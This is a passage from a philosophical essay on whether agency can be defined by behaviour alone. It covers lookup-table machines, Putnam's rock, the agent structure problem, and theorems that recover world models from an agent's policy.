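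Some of the necessary changes are easy to make. We can often tell a person that their actions now have different effects, and in a computer simulation we can rewrite the effects directly. It is much harder to change how a flame heats paper without also changing the flame, or to find out what a thermostat's designers would have done if heaters had always cooled rooms. In such cases we have to predict the result from what we already know, so the reliability of the verdict depends on the reliability of the prediction.

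The number of experiments also grows quickly with the number of variables. The mouse example has six variables, counting the mechanisms. If each had only two settings, checking every pair under every combination of the others would take 480 comparisons. With 20 variables, it would take about 100 million. These are our calculations, and Kenton and colleagues mention that more efficient methods exist. They claim only that the experiments are possible in principle and under some assumptions, and also recommend them as thought experiments to check whether a model of a system makes sense.

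A negative result is hard to interpret even when the experiment is possible. A mouse that doesn't switch may not want cheese, may not have noticed the change, or may have found the change too small to matter. As with a sleeping agent, we can only report which changes we made and how long we waited.

### Whether the criterion is still behavioural

The mouse can learn about the ice and the cheese only through its inputs, so its response to changed mechanisms is still covered by the input-output rule f, which is all that a behavioural criterion may depend on. Another appendix to *Discovering Agents* shows this learning through inputs in a program that repeatedly chooses between options with different rewards. The reward setting affects the reward in the first round, which affects the program's decision rule in the second. When we leave the first round out of the diagram, this influence appears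 as a direct arrow from the reward setting to the decision rule.

As with the rat in the maze, the mouse's f already includes whatever the mouse would learn from a change in its surroundings. Another system with the same f would choose with the same probabilities in the first trial, and so have the same chances of slipping and of finding cheese. The same would then be true of every later trial. If the experimenter changes only the surroundings and uses the same variables for both systems, the two must get the same verdict, so in that form the criterion is behavioural. In principle, the experimenter could leave the ice alone and give the mouse the inputs that different ice would have produced.

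If the criterion takes the creation process into account, it is no longer purely behavioural. Suppose one thermostat comes from a factory and another, with the same f, formed by accident. If the heater had cooled the room, the factory's designers would have built their thermostat differently, but nothing would have adjusted the accidental one. The factory's thermostat therefore meets the criterion and the accidental one doesn't, although no experiment on their inputs and outputs could tell them apart. We could make the criterion behavioural again by drawing the boundary around the thermostat, the factory and its designers, and counting what the designers learn about heaters among the inputs, but the verdict would then be about the manufacturer as well as the thermostat.

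## When two systems behave alike but work differently

Suppose we knew f completely. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* calls a rule like f the agent function, and distinguishes it from the agent program, which is whatever inside the system produces the outputs. Different programs can produce the same function, as the lamps with two and four internal states do. A behavioural criterion fails if two systems share a function but only one is an agent.

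### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it. Two systems could therefore behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though only one is intelligent.

Block's example was a machine that holds a one-hour conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every possible conversation of that length and keep those in which the machine's side sounds like an ordinary person. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. Block thought that any intelligence the machine displayed belonged to its programmers.

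Block was writing about intelligence, but we can build the same kind of machine to imitate an agent, or a thermostat. Suppose a thermostat's sensor gives only whole degrees from 15 to 24, so that there are ten possible readings. A lookup version stores one heater setting for each possible history. To cover 20 readings, it needs

10 + 10² + … + 10²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰ entries.

Filling in the table at a billion entries a second would take about 3,500 years. A table covering 80 readings would need about as many entries as there are atoms in the observable universe.

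An ordinary thermostat with two limits does the same job by storing only whether the heater is on. Its rule fits in a table with 20 entries, one for each combination of a reading and a current heater setting. The huge table is so large because it lists every history separately, although only the latest reading and the current setting matter. So a lookup table and a mechanism differ partly in how far someone has compressed the table.

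Imagine a table that lists what a cat would do in every situation it could meet in an hour. If the table (with a suitable body) is an agent, then an agent need not weigh up options or know what a mouse is. We could keep our behavioural criteria, and we would still predict the system well by supposing that it wanted mice. But it seems more natural to look for the goal in the process that filled in the table than in the table itself, since someone had to work out what a cat would do in each case. Kenton and colleagues treat frozen policies in much the same way.

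If the table is not an agent, no behavioural criterion can define agency, because any such criterion must classify the cat and the table alike. It could still be very good evidence of agency, because nobody will ever encounter such a table. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that lookup tables are practical only in fairly simple environments, and that a system using one can only interpolate naively when given an unfamiliar input or goal. The point about unfamiliar inputs applies only to incomplete tables, because a complete table has an entry for every input. An incomplete table has a different f from the cat, which we can discover by trying the inputs it lacks.

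The fact that we mainly want to know what a system will do, for example whether it will harm anyone, doesn't settle whether the behavioural definition is correct. Similarly, a patient may care only about their symptoms, but the infection that causes them is still inside the body.

### Putnam's rock

Conditions on a system's internal workings can also be too easy to meet. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object, including a rock, implements every finite automaton that takes no inputs. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them.

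Suppose a rock cools in air at 20 degrees, and its temperature at ten-minute intervals is 30, 29.2, 28.5 and 27.8 degrees. If we define state A as "at 30 or 28.5 degrees" and state B as "at 29.2 or 27.8 degrees", the rock goes through A, B, A, B and so implements an automaton that alternates between the two states. Because the rock never returns to an earlier temperature, we can define states to match any sequence, including the states of a computer that plays chess against itself. If running the right automaton were enough to make something an agent, the rock would be every kind of agent at once.

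David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the transitions must also hold in situations that did not occur. If the air had been at 25 degrees, the rock would have gone from 30 to 29.6, which is neither A nor B. He found that this requirement is still too weak for automata without inputs. An object can meet it if it has one part that runs like a clock and another that stays where it is set, like a dial, because we can assign a state of the automaton to each combination of time and dial position.

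Inputs and outputs make the requirement much harder to meet. The thermostat with two limits has two states and three kinds of input (below 19 degrees, above 21, and in between), so there are six transitions, and all six must hold whether or not anyone tests them. The output must also be a real heater turning on, not just a state of the rock that we have decided to call "on". The rock fails this requirement because no heater comes on when we hold ice against it.

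Putnam's trick depends on choosing the labels once the record is finished and there are no inputs left to try. This is a good reason to define behaviour to include responses to untried inputs. Once we fix the variables and ask how the rock would respond to any air temperature, it has a single function f, and we cannot relabel it as a chess program.

The argument still has some force, though. Chalmers showed that an object with the right inputs and outputs implements a plain automaton if it also has a part that records every input. The lookup thermostat has such a part, so it implements the same two-state automaton as the ordinary thermostat. To separate such systems, Chalmers proposed automata whose states have several parts, each of which must correspond to a different part of the object. This condition concerns the object's internal structure, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can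 check it.

### Short records and behaviour itself

Kagan and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot establish agency. They worry that if we rely only on behaviour, we will mistake mimicry for agency. But most of their examples show only that short records of behaviour or crude scores are not enough to establish it.

In one example, the best player at a poker table loses through bad luck. To recognise the player's skill, we have to imagine how they would have done with other cards. Those other outcomes are already part of f, and a longer record would help to reveal them. By our calculation, a player who wins 55 per cent of sessions has about a 16 per cent chance of having lost more sessions than they have won after 101 sessions, but less than a 0.1 per cent chance after 1,001. Someone who could also see the cards and the bets would need far fewer sessions to recognise the player's skill.

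Kagan and colleagues also point out that a brain keeps its capacity for agency when the body cannot carry out its instructions. But if we draw the boundary around the brain, the outputs are nerve signals, which an observer can still record and study.

Another example is programs built to explore as wide a range of actions and situations as they can. These can perform as well as programs that maximise reward, while their behaviour varies far more. Kagan and colleagues use this to argue that different mechanisms can produce the same outward behaviour, but only the performance is the same. If two mice always get the cheese, one by a single route and the other by a new route every day, they have equal scores but behave differently.

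Kagan and colleagues use thermostats to object to judging agency by behaviour at all. Modern thermostats can predict temperatures as well as react to them, but they say most people would still not call one a true agent, because nothing inside it evaluates alternatives. More behavioural data would not answer this objection. The example is weak, however, because opinion about thermostats is so divided, and a behavioural criterion could exclude them anyway for having such a simple f. Showing that behaviour is not enough requires two systems with the same f, one clearly an agent and the other clearly not, and the only candidate so far is a machine too large to build.

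### Whether agent-like behaviour requires agent-like structure

Systems that behave like agents but work differently, such as the lookup table, may be so rare that we can ignore them. *Agent structure problem* describes the conjecture that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. The agent theorist Scott Garrabrant discussed this conjecture in 2019, and John Wentworth, another agent theorist, later made it better known. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* counts behaviour as agent-like when the system changes how events turn out, and as more agent-like the more specific the target it seems to hit.

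In Wentworth's version, a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a model of the world and a search process. By a search process he means a fairly self-contained part that takes a problem and returns a plan. He doesn't accept proofs that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts, which rules out the good regulator theorem.

One suggested counterexample is a nuclear bomb, which drastically affects everything around it but scatters matter into a vast range of states, not a small one. Two others are a virus, which can make a whole population cough without modelling anything, and a computer running a prepared script, which can take over thousands of other computers. Neither is robust, because immune systems adapt and programmers repair the flaw that the script exploits.

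Natural selection is harder to dismiss as a non-agent. Given enough generations, it gets round new obstacles, yet it has no obvious model or planner separate from the organisms. A black hole gathers distant matter into a small region and is mostly vacuum, so it has little room for a model. We could require an agent's behaviour to depend on its starting situation. This would exclude the bomb and perhaps the black hole, but not natural selection.

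Modelling and planning can also be too closely mixed to separate. A program could start with a rough plan, sample a few models that fit the evidence, adjust the plan to work better in them, discard the models and repeat. In the long run, it should arrive at the same plan as a program that first builds one good model and then searches for a plan, though it will generally need more computation. Someone who inspected its memory would never find a lasting model. The conjecture might therefore hold only for systems that have to limit their computation.

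Limiting a system's size would exclude the lookup table, because a machine with a terabyte of memory cannot hold 10²⁰ entries. But many kinds of system fall between a table and a planner, including collections of rules of thumb, and nobody has shown that a size limit excludes those too. The conjecture is not yet precise enough to prove.

### Extracting a model from a policy

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, we can work out from its policy how its surroundings respond to its actions. This result covers the agent's model of its surroundings but not the search process.

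We can see how by replacing the mouse on ice with a robot that follows instructions. When it tries to step right from the middle square, it succeeds with probability p and otherwise slips left. We want to find p without examining the ice or opening the robot. We tell the robot to make 20 attempts, going back to the middle after each, and let it choose whether its goal is to end up on the right at most k times or more than k times. It must announce its choice with its first move. We give it this choice for every k from 0 to 20.

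A competent robot picks whichever result is more likely. If p is 0.75, the chance of at most 14 successes is about 38 per cent, and of at most 15, about 59 per cent. The robot therefore switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 15, and we estimate p as 15/20, or 0.75.

The theorem assumes that the surroundings have a finite number of states, that the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The policy must not be random. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals that the agent has to achieve in order. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. (The proof needs only a small selection of these goals.) The error in the estimate of p is then at most

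√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

A goal with twenty attempts has depth 41. With p = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.10, and reducing it to 0.01 takes goals of depth about 4,200. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If p is 0.001 at the same depth of 41, the error can be seven times p, so the agent may know almost nothing about such an event.

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Even so, the average error in the recovered model shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents mastered deeper goals.

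The result does not extend to agents whose goals all concern the next step. Such an agent needs to know at most which action is best, and Richens and colleagues prove that its policy puts no limits on the individual probabilities. The theorem is also of little use for our four cases, because we can't give instructions to a rock, a flame or a bacterium, and we can only set the temperature on a thermostat.

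*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't fully see their surroundings. The limit on the error is looser, about 0.20 for our robot instead of 0.10. δ must also be less than one half, because an agent that chose between the two goals by tossing a coin would do at least half as well as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing.

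Cifuentes also shows that simpler choices are enough if the policy is not random. Suppose a perfect robot would rather try for four successful steps in a row than a single slip. Then p⁴ is at least 1 − p, so p is at least 0.724. If it would rather try for a single slip than five successful steps in a row, p is at most 0.755. These two choices narrow p to a range of about 0.03.

This result is stronger than the good regulator theorem, which a doorstop satisfies with one unchanging belief, because no doorstop could achieve such a variety of goals. But Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Their method gives the policy inputs and records its outputs, so it depends only on f. A lookup table with the same outputs would give the same estimate of p, even if no part of it represented the ice. Whoever filled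 in the table would have needed to know about the ice or to have learned the right outputs by trial and error, which would provide the same information.

Cifuentes's extension includes an extreme case in which every state looks the same to the robot. The robot can then pursue these goals optimally by moving at random after its first move. It uses its knowledge of the ice only to choose that first move, and it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. This does not look much like planning, so the theorem leaves the agent structure problem open.

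### Adding a condition on the inside

Anyone who wants to exclude the lookup table has to say what should be inside an agent. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, propose that an agent condenses the states of its many small parts into a few large-scale variables ("internal coarse-graining"), which then constrain what the parts do ("downward causation"). They stress that neither process involves any new physical force. In a bacterium, for example, a network of chemical reactions condenses many molecular events into signals such as the level of CheY-P, a protein that controls the flagella.

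They then describe two gaps. The *internal gap* is the difference between the state the system's organisation anticipates and the state that follows. The *external gap* is the difference between the system's own dynamics and an observer's "as-if" model, which describes the system as if it were optimising something. For instance, *E. coli* turns down its respiration genes when the temperature rises, in anticipation of running out of oxygen. When experimenters reversed the usual relation between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. An as-if model that took the response as fixed would not have predicted this change.

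On their account, a system is an agent if and only if it has the loop of condensing and constraint, and the constraints come from its own activity instead of a designer's objective. The internal gap persists when regulation fails, so a sick or incompetent agent still counts. They apply the account to seven systems:

| System | Condenses its own state | Result constrains its parts | Internal–external gap | Agent? |
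|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| Variational autoencoder, a program that compresses data | Yes | No | Not applicable | No |
| Watt governor, which regulates an engine's speed | No | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| Braitenberg vehicle, with sensors wired straight to its motors | No | No | Not applicable | No |
| Deep learning system, such as a language model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
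| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minimal |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maximal |

The language model and the bacterium differ only in the gap. Horibe and Suzuki say the model has no gap because engineers trained it to match an outside objective. Whether a system counts as an agent then depends on its history, as it did when Kenton and colleagues included the creation process. One could object that natural selection also shaped the bacterium from outside.

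It is also unclear what would count as evidence of the external gap. Horibe and Suzuki note that the network *E. coli* uses to steer is mathematically equivalent to an optimal as-if model, but they hold that even a perfect match would not by itself show that a system was not an agent. So by the gap they do not mean an error in prediction. They suggest changing the conditions and seeing whether the system reorganises itself in ways that no fixed as-if model captures. But a fixed model of a single bacterium's f would capture any such changes within the bacterium's lifetime. They also say that the gap is a matter of how the system is organised, in which case we have to look inside to find it. They admit that the current measures of this are still an outsider's evaluations.

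We can apply the account to the remaining cases ourselves. A simple thermostat resembles the Watt governor and fails for the same reason. The lookup table also fails, because it keeps a separate entry for every history instead of condensing them. The flame is harder to exclude. Its updraught arises from the motion of many gas molecules and in turn carries them along, so it seems to meet the first two conditions at least as well as some of the patterns that Horibe and Suzuki cite. No designer chose its shape, either. To exclude it, they would have to show that a flame leaning in a draught does not anticipate being upright, while a bacterium in poor conditions does anticipate better ones.
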